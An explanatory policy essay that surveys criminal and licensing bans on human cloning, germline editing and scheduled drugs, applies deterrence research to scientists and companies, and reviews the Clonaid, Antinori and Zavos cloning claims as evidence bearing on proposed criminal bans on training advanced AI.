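# Criminal bans on research: what they achieved in cloning, germline editing and drug science, and what they suggest for AI training

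## What the laws forbid and how their success can be judged

Governments steer most research with money, permits and ethics committees, but they have made a few kinds crimes that can send a scientist to prison. The best-known case is human cloning, which dozens of countries outlawed, most of them after a Scottish team announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997. Some of the same laws forbid changes to human DNA that children would inherit. Drug laws are older and broader, and in most countries they make it a crime to handle certain substances without official permission, even in a laboratory.

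Legislators and campaigners have recently proposed making it a crime to train the most advanced AI systems, and a US bill of September 2026 would carry a sentence of up to 20 years in prison. Cloning, embryo editing and drug science are among the few fields where governments have used the threat of prison to hold back research, so they offer some evidence on whether such threats work. That evidence is easy to misread because several of the laws in these fields forbid much less than people suppose.

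### Cloning, germline editing and scheduled drugs

Most cloning laws are aimed at nuclear transfer, the technique that produced Dolly the sheep. Health Canada's *Prohibitions related to scientific research and clinical applications* explains that scientists remove the nucleus from an egg, inject a cell from an existing person or animal, and stimulate the egg to divide. The resulting embryo has the same nuclear DNA as the donor of the cell. The rest of its DNA, less than 1% of the total, comes from the egg and is found in the mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy.

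In reproductive cloning, a doctor places a cloned embryo in a womb in the hope of a birth. In research cloning, which older documents call "therapeutic cloning", the embryo stays in the laboratory and scientists take stem cells from it. The laboratory steps for making the embryo are the same, so a country that allows research cloning allows people to make embryos that someone could unlawfully try to bring to birth.

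Germline editing is a change to the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos that later generations can inherit. The usual tool is CRISPR, in which a guide molecule leads a cutting enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA and the cell alters the sequence as it repairs the cut. Doctors already use CRISPR on the blood cells of patients with sickle-cell disease, but the patients' children do not inherit those changes. A change made in an early embryo can reach every cell of the future child, including those that will make eggs or sperm. Here too, editing an embryo in a dish is different from starting a pregnancy with it.

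Drug scheduling applies to substances rather than procedures. The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules by their potential for abuse, their accepted medical use and the dependence they cause. Schedule I, the most restricted, covers drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, such as LSD and heroin. Britain has a similar Schedule 1, but it excludes heroin because British doctors prescribe it for severe pain. A drug usually leaves Schedule I on evidence that it has a medical use, but researchers have to handle the restricted drug to produce that evidence.

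### Three legal forms

People use "ban" for quite different legal arrangements. A criminal ban makes an act an offence whoever does it, and no office can permit it. Germany bans cloning this way.

A licensing regime allows work done with official permission and punishes anyone who does it without that permission. The UK Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* forbade anyone to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body "except in pursuance of a licence". The Controlled Substances Act has the same structure, since a scientist who registers with the Drug Enforcement Administration can lawfully study a Schedule I drug. Citing American drug law as a prohibition of research is therefore a mistake, even if its penalties are heavy.

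A funding or review bar withholds public money or regulatory review from work that remains lawful in itself. According to The New Atlantis' *State Laws on Human Cloning*, an undated survey from about 2011, restrictions on federal funding were the only federal measures aimed at human cloning in the United States. A privately funded laboratory could continue such work, subject to state law.

In practice the forms overlap. Japan formally permitted research cloning, but The New Atlantis' *Overview of International Human Embryonic Stem Cell Laws*, of about the same date, reports that delays in the approval process held the work back. A licence that nobody can get in reasonable time has much the same effect on law-abiding scientists as a ban. Countries also combine the forms. Britain, for example, licenses embryo research but prohibits certain pregnancies outright.

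### What the statutes punish

| Law | Year | Act forbidden | Maximum penalty | Laboratory work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Human Reproductive Cloning Act | 2001, replaced in 2009 | Placing in a woman an embryo made other than by fertilisation | 10 years, a fine, or both | Not covered |
| Britain, Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 as amended in 2008 | In force 2009 | Placing in a woman any embryo that is cloned or has altered DNA | 10 years, a fine, or both | Lawful with a licence; usually up to 2 years without one |
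| Germany, Embryo Protection Act | 1990 | Cloning an embryo; altering human germline cells | 5 years or a fine | Covered, with narrow exceptions |
| France, bioethics law | 2004 | Reproductive cloning; research cloning | 30 years and €7.5 million; 7 years and €100,000 | Covered, at the lower penalty |
| Canada, Assisted Human Reproduction Act | 2004 | Creating a human clone for any purpose; making heritable changes to a human cell or embryo | 10 years, C$500,000, or both | Covered |
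| China, Criminal Law, Article 336-1 | In force 2021 | Implanting an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal | 7 years and a fine | Not covered |
| United States, Controlled Substances Act | 1970 | Making, distributing or possessing a scheduled drug without authorisation | For most Schedule I drugs, 20 years for a first offence of making or distributing; life for large quantities or if someone dies | Lawful with registration |

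The two British entries show how a ban on one cloning technique can miss another. Parliament considered cloning in 1990 and barred licences for replacing the nucleus of a cell in an embryo. The scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep instead replaced the nucleus of an unfertilised egg. On 15 November 2001 the High Court held that embryos made this way fell outside the 1990 Act, so nobody needed a licence to make them and the licensing authority could no longer prevent reproductive cloning by refusing one. Ministers introduced a bill six days later and it became law on 4 December, as the explanatory notes to the Department of Health's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* (2001) record. The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in January 2002, which brought research cloning back under licence.

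The UK Parliament then stopped naming forbidden techniques. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* defines a "permitted embryo" and forbids anyone to place any other kind in a woman. A permitted embryo comes from an egg and a sperm with unaltered DNA, has had no change to the DNA of any cell, and has gained no cells except by its own division. This definition excludes cloned embryos, edited embryos and any other kind that laboratories may later devise. Ministers can make an exception by regulation for treatments that prevent serious mitochondrial disease. The amended 1990 Act sets a penalty of ten years in prison for placing a forbidden embryo in a woman and two years for most embryo work done without a licence. Some laboratory acts also carry ten years, including keeping an embryo after the body's main axis begins to form, at about 14 days.

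Germany restricted laboratory work much more, and did so before Dolly. The Bundestag's *Act for Protection of Embryos* (1990) punishes anyone who causes a human embryo to develop with the same genetic information as another embryo or person, whether or not a pregnancy follows. It also punishes the artificial alteration of germline cells, including the fertilised egg. A scientist may alter an egg or a sperm outside the body if nobody can use it for fertilisation. The Act's early date makes it hard to apply to clones made by nuclear transfer, which carry the egg's mitochondrial DNA and so don't have quite the same genetic information as the donor. The German ethics centre DRZE notes a continuing dispute over the "same genetic information" criterion in *Legal regulation of research cloning in Germany*.

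Of the cloning and embryo laws in the table, the French one has the heaviest penalties. In 2006 the health ministry, answering the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 101991*, said that the 2004 law treats reproductive cloning as a crime against the human species. A person who carries out the cloning alone faces 30 years in prison. The deputy Georges Fenech, in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 46147*, cited a provision that imposes life imprisonment for joining a group that takes material steps towards cloning.

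The Parliament of Canada's *Assisted Human Reproduction Act* (2004) sets the same ten-year maximum sentence for a laboratory that makes a cloned embryo for stem cells and a clinic that tries to bring one to term. Health Canada interprets the section on heritable changes as also covering mitochondrial replacement, a treatment Britain allows.

China was late to adopt a criminal ban. The Library of Congress (2018) found that Chinese rules allowed research on edited embryos and prohibited their use to make babies, but that the Criminal Law contained no specific crime. The 2003 ethics guidelines had no penalties, and the maximum fine for a medical institution that broke the rules on assisted reproduction was 30,000 yuan, about US$4,300. Prosecutors had to charge He Jiankui, the scientist behind the first gene-edited babies, with practising medicine illegally. Article 336-1 created a specific crime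 from 1 March 2021. It applies when the circumstances are "serious" and carries up to three years in prison, or up to seven, the maximum China Daily reported, in especially serious cases.

China has since added administrative penalties. The State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025), in force since 1 May 2026, counts implanting manipulated embryos as clinical research. A medical institution that conducts prohibited clinical research faces a fine of 1 million to 10 million yuan, or 10 to 20 times its illegal gains if those gains reach 1 million yuan. The people responsible can be banned from such research for ten years or for life. For a career clinical researcher, a lifetime ban may be as harsh as a short prison sentence.

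China and Britain therefore reserve their most serious offence almost entirely for implantation and tolerate much research on embryos in the dish. They are not unusual. *Variations and voids*, a survey of cloning law in 30 countries from about 2004, lists 14 that prohibited both reproductive and research cloning. Another eight banned or suspended reproductive cloning but permitted research cloning or left its status open. The Netherlands banned reproductive cloning and suspended research cloning, and seven countries had no national statute. Some countries have since changed their laws. Australia, one of the 14, began to license research cloning in 2006.

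Where the law forbids only implanting an edited embryo, a laboratory that edits embryos and publishes the results is acting legally, and its papers are not evidence that the ban has failed. Such a law also does not try to stop knowledge from growing, and each lawful experiment may make implantation easier for someone willing to break the law.

### Gene-edited babies in American law

The United States restricts the making of gene-edited babies through a clause that Congress first added to the yearly budget of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in December 2015 and has renewed since. No federal statute makes it a crime, although it is often described as one.

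The clause works through the FDA's control of clinical trials. The agency regards an edited embryo meant for a pregnancy as a biological product, so a clinic must apply for an exemption before testing one in patients. Under the fiscal 2026 text (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2025), the FDA may not spend money even to acknowledge an application for research that creates or modifies a human embryo to carry a heritable genetic change. Any such application is "deemed to have not been received", so the exemption cannot take effect. The clause creates no offence and sets no penalty, and Congress has to renew it in each budget. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed a fiscal 2027 bill with the same wording on 4 June 2026.

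A clinic that went ahead regardless could face charges under the general law on unapproved drugs, where a first offence without fraud carries up to a year in prison. This is much less severe than French or Canadian law. The clause does not cover research on edited embryos that never leave the laboratory, and federal law leaves that research to private funders and the states.

Only some US states ban reproductive cloning, although Health Canada lists the United States among countries whose legislation bans it. The New Atlantis counted seven states that ban all human cloning and ten that ban only cloning to produce children. These laws do little to restrict editing. California defines cloning by the transfer of a nucleus, while Illinois and Missouri allow only the product of an egg and a sperm to be implanted, which usually includes edited embryos. Congress came close to a national ban in 2001,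 when the House passed a bill to criminalise both reproductive and research cloning. *What Anticloning Laws Say and Do* (2005), a chapter in *Illegal Beings*, attributes the bill's failure to some senators' wish to keep research cloning legal. No federal ban on reproductive cloning passed, although almost nobody in the debate defended it.

### Deterrence, displacement, delay and underground work

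A law against research can have several effects, and more than one at a time. Each would leave different traces.

Deterrence means that people who would have done the work refrain because of the law. The best evidence would be a team that had the skill, money and desire to proceed but dropped its plans on legal advice. Weaker evidence would be a fall in activity after a law took effect, with no similar fall in comparable places without such a law.

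Displacement occurs when the work moves to a country, institution or technique that the law does not cover. Evidence of displacement must trace the same scientists, investors or patients to the new setting, since work found abroad might have gone on there anyway. Legislators have sometimes tried to prevent such moves. Germany's Stem Cell Act of 2002 made it a crime for German scientists to use embryonic stem cells in other countries, until the legislature removed the provision in 2008. Judgements of displacement also depend on whether one considers a law's effects at home or worldwide. If a German doctor gives up a plan at home and carries it out overseas, the law has achieved its aim in Germany but changed little for the world.

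If a ban delayed research, the dates should show the work stopping and later resuming, lawfully or not. Australia prohibited all human cloning in 2002, then in 2006 allowed research cloning under licence, for embryos of up to 14 days. If Australian laboratories took up research cloning soon after the change, the ban had mostly postponed their work. If they did not, either they had lost interest or the law had never been the obstacle.

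Underground work continues in the same country, hidden from the authorities. Evidence of it usually emerges late, if at all, through a colleague who talks, a patient who complains, a birth, or a raid for some other reason. China's 2025 regulation is partly an attempt to make detection more likely. It requires health departments to reward people whose reports prove true and institutions to keep permanent records of studies involving offspring, though the records requirement will catch only those who keep honest records.

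### Why an absence of known cases proves little

In *On the Legal Interest of Illegally Implanting Gene-Edited or Cloned Embryos* (2022), an article on the new Chinese offence, Ye says that no other country had ever had a case. This doesn't show that the bans deterred anyone, because there have been no cases in countries without a statute either, just as there have been none in Germany, where the penalty is five years in prison, or in France, where it is thirty.

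The trouble is that a count of known violations mixes several quantities. Let N be the number of teams that would break the rule if no law existed, d the share of them that the law deters, and p the chance that the authorities or the press find out about a team that goes ahead. The expected number of known cases is then

N × (1 − d) × p.

The number of known cases will be zero if the law deters everyone, but also if nobody was able or willing to do the work, or if nobody gets caught. An empty record can therefore be weak evidence that a law works, as an invented example shows. Suppose that five teams would try, that the law deters none of them, and that each has a 20% chance of exposure. The probability of seeing no case is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so a useless law would appear fully effective about a third of the time. If the chance of exposure were 90%, this would happen only about once in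 100,000 times, and an empty record would be strong evidence that something had stopped those teams, though not necessarily the criminal law.

In human cloning, N may well have been small. Producing a healthy child by nuclear transfer would be difficult and dangerous, few couples have a reason to want a cloned child, and a scientist who tried would risk losing every grant and post. Norms can also restrain scientists where no statute exists. Singapore had no specific legislation on stem cells when The New Atlantis surveyed it, but its scientists followed the recommendations of a government advisory committee, including a complete ban on reproductive cloning.

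Judging a ban's effect requires estimating the course research would have taken without the law. Nobody can observe that course, and all the ways of estimating it have weaknesses. Comparing the years before and after a ban can confuse the law's effects with those of changes in the science. From 2006, for example, scientists learned to turn ordinary adult cells into cells that behave much like embryonic ones. Health Canada expects this method to replace research cloning, so a decline in research cloning after that date could have happened without any law. Comparing countries avoids that problem but has another, because countries that outlaw embryo research tend to be those where fewer people wanted to do it or pay for it.

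The end of a ban should be more revealing, because people it was holding back could then go ahead. Louisiana's 1999 law against reproductive cloning expired in 2003, and the state did not renew it. But this is a poor test, because the FDA was asserting authority over human cloning nationwide, so anyone who wanted to clone a human in Louisiana would still have had to deal with the agency.

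## What deterrence research predicts for scientists and companies

Known violations of research bans are too rare to show how many people the bans deterred. Economists and criminologists have studied more common crimes and have a fair idea of how burglars, car thieves and polluting companies respond to the threat of punishment. Scientists differ from most of these offenders, but deterrence theory can also describe their choices and help show which differences matter.

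### Becker's model of the decision to offend

The standard model dates from 1968 and is the work of the economist Gary Becker. People who break the law need not have unusual motives, as Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (reprinted 1974); their benefits and costs differ from other people's. In this model a person offends if

q × U(Y − f) + (1 − q) × U(Y) > U(L).

Here q is the chance of conviction, Y is the gain from the offence, including psychological gains such as fame, and f is the punishment in the same units. L is what the person could gain by spending the time lawfully, and U converts each outcome into satisfaction. Hjalmarsson, Machin and Pinotti (2024), in *Crime and the Labor Market*, stress the importance of L, the lawful career that an offender gives up. The condition is simpler for someone indifferent to risk, who offends if the gain over lawful work, Y − L, exceeds q ×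 f.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scientist values the fame from a forbidden experiment at 30 points more than the lawful alternative, and would keep that fame even if convicted. The scientist has a 20% chance of being caught. Being caught would end the scientist's career, a loss of 80 points, and lead to five years in prison, a loss of 4 points per year.

| Case | Chance of being caught | Cost if caught | Expected cost | Extra gain | Choice |
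|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 80 + 20 = 100 | 20 | 30 | Goes ahead |
| Chance of being caught doubles | 40% | 80 + 20 = 100 | 40 | 30 | Refrains |
| Sentence doubles to ten years | 20% | 80 + 40 = 120 | 24 | 30 | Goes ahead |

Doubling the chance of being caught doubles the scientist's expected loss, while doubling the sentence raises it by only a fifth. Most of the loss is the end of a career, which follows from exposure whatever the judge decides. A longer sentence alone would deter this scientist only if it exceeded 17.5 years.

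The example also leaves out that a scientist who wants credit for an experiment has to announce it, which is close to confessing. If the chance of being caught is near 100%, the expected penalty is about 100 points and the experiment isn't worth doing, unless the scientist expects the authorities to forgive it. Someone who does the work for money, or to give a couple a child, can keep it secret.

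If offenders risked only prison, the two kinds of doubling would deter a risk-neutral person equally. Becker showed that the chance of conviction matters more to people who enjoy risk, and the size of the punishment more to those who dislike it. The model also helps to explain why long sentences appeal to governments. Police and courts are expensive, so if offenders are risk-neutral, a government can save money by catching very few of them and punishing those few very heavily. Becker saw a tendency of this kind in English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

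### Certainty and severity

Later research gives little support to that policy. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin writes that the certainty of being caught deters people more effectively than the severity of the punishment. The literature is large enough that Dölling, Entorf and colleagues selected 700 studies for one meta-analysis, *Is Deterrence Effective?* (2009). But much of it is weak, because crime rates and punishment affect each other, and because prison reduces crime partly by locking offenders up rather than by deterring people.

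Nagin singles out five studies of imprisonment as convincing. In a randomised trial, people who faced an imminent risk of even a short jail term became much more likely to pay overdue court fines. Under California's "three strikes" law, people one conviction away from a sentence of 25 years or more had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar offenders further from that threshold. The other three studies found no deterrent effect. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent benefit in Richmond, Virginia. Young people in Florida did not offend noticeably less when they turned 18 and became subject to the harsher adult courts. A national survey of American youths found much the same, although the respondents knew that their risk of jail had risen. Nagin concludes that the first increments of punishment deter crime, but that adding years to an already long sentence achieves little.

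One Italian study, by contrast, found that each 10% increase in the sentence released prisoners would face if they reoffended cut convictions by 7.4%. But the prisoners facing longer sentences had also spent less time in overcrowded jails, and an analysis by Coefficient Giving, a US grant-making organisation, suggests that this may explain some of their better behaviour.

The evidence that certainty of capture deters crime comes mostly from policing. When terror alerts put about 50% more police around the National Mall in Washington, crime there fell. When German forces arrested the entire Danish police in 1944, robbery rose sharply, but fraud rose much less. Forbidden research resembles fraud more than robbery, because it happens indoors among people who know one another, where no patrol would notice it. Nagin thinks that police deter mainly by being visible before a crime, and doubts that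 better investigation afterwards raises the risk of capture much. In a laboratory, technicians, ethics committees and suppliers are best placed to act as a visible deterrent.

People's beliefs about their chances of being punished also matter. They learn from seeing others escape punishment, which Mears and Stafford (2025), in *Getting Deterrence Right*, describe as a neglected part of deterrence. They also criticise researchers for testing certainty, severity and speed separately, although every punishment combines all three. A severe penalty may have almost no effect when the chance of receiving it is very low, but more when the chance is substantial. In their view, it remains unclear under what conditions legal punishments deter crime.

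How far these findings apply to scientists is uncertain. Offenders in most countries are disproportionately young, male and poorly educated; Hjalmarsson and colleagues report that 41% of US prisoners in 1997 had not finished high school. A senior biologist is used to planning years ahead and may take a ten-year sentence more seriously than a teenage car thief does. If scientists also dislike risk, Becker's model implies that severity should matter more to them than to the people in Nagin's studies. But scientists also have more to lose from exposure itself, so a long sentence adds less to the deterrent. They have better lawful work available too, and *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017) reports considerable evidence that attractive lawful jobs reduce crime. Most scientists should therefore be easier to deter than most criminals, and a moderate sentence with a real chance of exposure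 should be enough for most of them.

### What deters companies

Much advanced research takes place in companies, where several people may share a decision. The most thorough evidence on corporate offending is *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration. It found 265 eligible studies of whether laws, punishments and regulation reduce corporate crime. Some were experiments or surveys that asked people what they would do in a hypothetical situation. Others compared offending before and after a policy change, or looked for correlations in official records. Many did not report the figures needed to calculate an effect.

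The reviewers calculated 25 average effects. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence, but only four of those were statistically significant. The table gives the main results from studies that measured correlations at one point in time. A positive number means more of the measure was associated with less offending.

| Measure | Whose offending | Effect sizes averaged | Average correlation | 95% interval |
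|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Individuals | 11 | 0.029 | −0.08 to 0.14 |
| Punishment | Companies | 10 | 0.083 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Individuals | 2 | 0.095 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Companies | 18 | −0.061 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Several measures combined | Individuals | 5 | 0.096 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| Several measures combined | Companies | 6 | 0.114 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

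In five comparisons of companies, having a law at all made little measurable difference. The average effect was 0.021 standard deviations, just short of statistical significance. The evidence on how companies respond to inspections and similar policies conflicts. Eight studies that compared groups found a large deterrent effect, but the 18 correlations in the table point slightly in the opposite direction.

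Combined measures were the only category with a consistent effect on both individuals and companies. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey 2016), a journal version of the review, reports the same pattern across 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. This support for combining measures is weaker than it sounds, because a correlation of 0.114 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in offending, and none of these averages comes from studies that followed companies over time. Researchers also often produced a "combined" measure by merging several measures into one index, for example the perceived risks of inspection and of prosecution. Such a study cannot show whether adding inspections to a criminal penalty works better than the penalty alone. *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), a commentary on the findings, points out that finding the right mixture of punishment and persuasion still requires research.

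Research on street crime gives the idea some independent support. *Focused deterrence can reduce crime*, a review of 50 controlled evaluations, found 23% less crime where the authorities combined targeted warnings and enforcement with community action. Nagin cautions that when a programme combines many measures, it is hard to know which worked.

Simpson and colleagues also found that less rigorous studies tended to show stronger deterrence, so the true effects may be smaller still. They suggest that large companies may respond slowly to new rules or defy them, whereas individual managers care about their standing with regulators and can lose their jobs. Nearly half of the effect sizes they analysed concern environmental offences, and another 30% concern financial ones. Breaking these rules usually saves or makes money in the ordinary course of business. A research ban may threaten a company's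 main product, which gives it a stronger reason to resist or relocate.

### Moving the work elsewhere

Studies of "hot spots" policing, which concentrates officers on the few places with the most crime, suggest that a crackdown on one street generally doesn't push crime into the next. Nagin describes a review of nine evaluations, seven of which found significant reductions in crime. None of the nine found material displacement to nearby streets, and in some cases crime fell there too. This is probably because much street crime depends on a local opportunity, and an offender who loses it doesn't look for another.

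These studies are poor evidence about research. They measured displacement only to the immediate surroundings, so they would have missed an offender who left for another city. More importantly, burglary is still a crime wherever the burglar moves, but a scientist who moves to a country without a ban is no longer breaking any law, unless the home country also punishes work abroad, as Germany once did. Scientists often change countries during a normal career, and laboratory equipment is for sale almost everywhere.

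Moving abroad also has drawbacks, such as lost colleagues, grants and family ties. If the scientist in the example puts these at 25 points, working abroad leaves a net gain of 5. Working at home initially leaves a net gain of 10, so the scientist stays. Once the chance of being caught doubles, working at home brings an expected loss of 10, and the scientist leaves. The stricter policy would therefore push the work abroad without ending it. If the scientist put the drawbacks of moving at more than 30 points, the same policy would end the work altogether. The prediction therefore depends on how many countries permit the work and how much of what a scientist needs is available only at home.

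### Obedience without prosecution

In Becker's model, a law deters people through the punishment they expect for breaking it, but people also learn from a law what their society considers wrong. Simpson and colleagues describe two ways this can prevent offences without punishment. People who learn that an act is a crime may accept that they should not do it, and those who see someone else doing it may be more willing to report it.

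Scientists should be unusually responsive to both effects because they can do little alone. A biologist needs an employer, ethics approval, trained colleagues, suppliers and a journal. A university's lawyers will not approve a criminal experiment, and a journal editor has good reason to refuse the paper. Each of them can stop the work long before a prosecutor hears of it, and loses little by doing so. A criminal statute could therefore restrain a whole profession without ever being enforced.

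This argument is based on how science is organised, and there is little measured evidence for it. Its weak point is that a professional code or a funding rule might produce the same compliance. A criminal law adds most where the profession is divided, or where researchers can work with private money and don't need to publish in journals.

Punishment can also backfire. *How Punishment Affects Crime*, a review by van Rooij, Kuiper and Piquero, includes effects that undermine the law's legitimacy. The published version, *How Legal Punishment Affects Crime* (2025), lists five mechanisms by which punishment reduces crime and eight by which it increases crime, with mixed evidence for many of them. Authorities can rely on scientists to help enforce a ban on work that most of them already reject. If many scientists think the work is valuable, they may look for loopholes and keep quiet about colleagues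 who break the rules.

### The most determined people

One objection is that a ban is least likely to deter the people it most needs to stop. They may believe they are saving lives or making history, and some have already lost or left their careers. In the example, a scientist with no career left would lose only 20 points if caught. The gain is 30 points, so this scientist would go ahead even if certain of spending five years in prison.

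The objection is stronger for research than for ordinary crime, because a city that cuts burglary by 20% has done well, while a ban on cloned or gene-edited babies aims to prevent every case. Suppose 20 teams could do the work and, under the ban, each independently has a 95% chance of refraining. The probability that at least one goes ahead is still 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

A law that cannot deter a determined leader may still deprive the project of staff and money, because the embryologists, nurses or investors it needs may be much less committed and have ordinary careers to protect. The leader can keep asking until someone agrees, but each refusal delays the project and leaves one more person who knows about the plan. This effect is weakest for work that one or two people can do with equipment they already own.

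## Case histories: attempts at human cloning

Around 2001, three people became known for announcing that they would clone a human being. Brigitte Boisselier was a French chemist who ran the company Clonaid. Severino Antinori was an Italian fertility doctor, and Panos Zavos was a reproductive physiologist in Kentucky who worked with Antinori for a time. None of them ever showed that a cloned child existed. All three persisted despite the contempt of most scientists, so they resemble the determined people a ban is least likely to deter.

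### Clonaid and the Nitro laboratory

Clonaid belonged to the Raelians, a religious movement whose members believe that extraterrestrials created humanity by cloning. The movement's founder, Claude Vorilhon, set up the company in the Bahamas in 1997, soon after the news of Dolly. In 2000 Boisselier found a backer in Mark Hunt, a lawyer and former state legislator in Charleston, West Virginia, whose ten-month-old son had died after heart surgery. Hunt leased a room in a former high school in nearby Nitro and equipped it as a laboratory.

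No federal statute forbade human cloning, but the FDA maintained that it already had authority over it. The agency's acting head first made this claim on a radio talk show in January 1998, according to Javitt and Hudson's *Regulating (for the Benefit of) Future Persons*. Boisselier and Zavos had been publicising their plans for months before the FDA wrote to them in March 2001, the week they testified to Congress, according to Weiss's *Scientists Testify on Human Cloning Plans* (2001). In its *Letter to Associations* (2001), the agency told professional associations that anyone who wanted to clone a human being had to apply first, and that no such study could proceed while major safety questions remained open. Because the FDA required review under general drug law, Clonaid's story is only indirect evidence about criminal bans.

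Boisselier told Congress that her team was working with cow cells in an unnamed U.S. state without an anti-cloning law. State bans may have influenced where she put the laboratory, but Hunt lived nearby, which is at least as likely a reason.

The FDA's criminal investigators inspected the laboratory in mid-April, after the building's caretaker became suspicious and contacted the police. They found modern equipment and the poorly documented work of a graduate student, who had been taking eggs from the ovaries of slaughtered cows. There were no human eggs, so Boisselier argued that the investigators had no grounds to close the laboratory. But she promised in writing not to attempt human cloning or do research on human eggs in the United States until Congress or the courts had settled whether cloning was legal. An FDA spokesman described these terms in WWRN's *Group to move cloning efforts offshore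 after FDA warning* (June 2001). A federal grand jury in Syracuse, New York, had also subpoenaed her home telephone records, according to CNN's *FDA Raids Raelian Cloning Lab* (2001). Boisselier never faced charges over the laboratory.

She then told CNN, in an interview for *Raelian Researchers Hope to Clone Humans* (2001), that a new laboratory in a country she did not name would carry out nuclear transfer with human cells, while the American laboratory continued with lawful work. She doubted the FDA's authority but did not want to spend time and money fighting it in court. The agency had obtained its undertaking with a threat that nobody had tested, and she might have won. California Healthline's *FDA Authority to Restrict Cloning Debatable* (2001) reported that legal experts questioned whether the agency's position would survive a challenge. Javitt and Hudson thought that the FDA could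 make a plausible case, but criticised it for never saying which part of the cloning process was the drug.

It is less clear how much work the threat stopped, because Hunt gave two different accounts. In August 2001 he said that he had promised the FDA there would be no human cloning in Nitro until the legal question was resolved. Boisselier then told a television interviewer that a cloned baby was six weeks away, and the FDA asked Hunt whether he had misled it. He closed the laboratory and changed the locks, according to WWRN's *Lawyer severs ties with cloning group*. In December 2002 he told Gallagher and Oliver (2002), in *Couple gave cult $1m to clone son*, that Boisselier's team had been doing almost no work, so he and his wife had already decided not to renew her contract when the FDA learned of the laboratory.

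The accounts also disagree about money. Hunt said in 2001 that he had spent less than $500,000, while Boisselier spoke of a $1 million investment. The laboratory had handled only cow eggs and was nowhere near cloning a person, so the FDA may have stopped a plan but hardly any research.

On 27 December 2002 Boisselier announced at a Florida hotel that a cloned girl called Eve had been born the day before, and promised independent DNA tests within nine days. The FDA began to gather facts, but it had jurisdiction only if some of the work had taken place in the United States (Greenhouse, 2002, *F.D.A. Exploring Human Cloning Claim*). A Florida lawyer asked a court to appoint a guardian for Eve. The judge dropped the case after Boisselier testified that Eve was in Israel and that she had seen the child only on videotape (WWRN, *Group linked to space alien cult says first cloned baby is in Israel*).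 By then Clonaid had withdrawn the offer of DNA tests, saying that the guardianship petition had frightened the parents.

By March 2003 the company was claiming to have cloned five babies and offering its services in Brazil for about $200,000 per clone. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the only evidence it ever produced was a photograph.

Soon after the inspection, Boisselier announced that Clonaid would move abroad. But nobody has shown that a foreign laboratory did any cloning, so this is not a confirmed case of research being displaced to another country.

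Her announcements had a clearer effect on legislation. The March 2001 hearing convinced the committee's leaders that the country needed a ban, and the House passed one that July. After a newspaper reported that two Singaporean couples had signed up with Clonaid, Singapore's Ministry of Health warned the public about the company in *MOH's Response To Clonaid's Claim On Cloning Babies* (2004) and said that a bill with a maximum sentence of ten years would soon go to parliament. This makes before-and-after comparisons of such laws harder, because the alarm that prompted them might have died down anyway.

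### Antinori and Zavos

Antinori was already famous for helping a 62-year-old woman to become pregnant, and Zavos had been a professor at the University of Kentucky. Both had more relevant experience than Boisselier, and both planned from the start to work where legal restrictions on cloning did not apply. Zavos told Congress that he hoped to clone a person within two years outside the United States, where the FDA had no authority. Klotzko's August 2001 article *In Cloning, Will One Person Really Make a Difference?* mentions rumours that a Mediterranean country had agreed to host Antinori. Eight of the women who had approached him were reportedly British, and they would have had to travel abroad because the British licensing authority had said it would refuse any application for reproductive cloning.

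The table lists the two men's main claims up to 2006. Those from early and mid-2002 come from Mishra (2002), in the *Boston Globe*.

| Date | Who | Claim | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2002 | Zavos | Ten infertile couples selected, with success likely by early 2003 | None |
| April 2002 | Antinori | A patient eight weeks pregnant with a clone | None |
| June 2002 | Antinori | Five pregnancies, with at least one birth due in December | None |
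| December 2002 | Zavos | Pregnancies abroad that would soon produce clones | None |
| 2003 | Zavos | A cloned embryo of eight to ten cells, frozen for later analysis | A journal article |
| 2006 | Zavos | Attempts in several women, none of whom became pregnant, and embryos of four cells | Disputed |

The last claim is hard to reconcile with Zavos's statement in December 2002 that his experiments had already led to pregnancies. The four-cell embryos may not have been embryos. The bioethicist William Hurlbut pointed out in First Things' *Attempts at Reproductive Cloning Ongoing* (2006) that an egg contains enough RNA and other material to divide a few times without a working nucleus. A few early divisions therefore don't prove that the transferred nucleus was working.

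Fear of prosecution is a weak explanation for the secrecy of these projects where the work was legal, and people were making unverifiable claims long before there were cloning laws. In 1978 the science journalist David Rorvik published a book about a millionaire who had supposedly had himself cloned. According to *The Historical Development of Cloning Technology and the Role of Regulation* (Paul, 2003), Rorvik cited the child's privacy as a reason for withholding proof, much as Clonaid did later. The word "clone" still attracts attention. In July 2026 the American entrepreneur Bryan Johnson announced that he had cloned himself "as a newborn". *Bryan Johnson Says He's Cloned Himself "As a Newborn"* (Landymore, 2026) explained that he actually had a dish of his own cells reprogrammed into stem cells.

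### Biology as an alternative explanation

Perhaps there were no clones because nobody could make one. In 2001 the evidence for this was strong. The FDA official Kathryn Zoon (2001) told Congress that Dolly's creators failed 276 times before they succeeded. Paul puts the typical failure rate in cloning mammals at 97%, with many of the animals dying during pregnancy or at birth.

These rates give a rough idea of the would-be cloners' chances. If each of the ten couples Zavos selected had received one cloned embryo with a 3% chance of a live birth, the probability of no births would have been 0.97^10, or about 74%, even with no law in the way.

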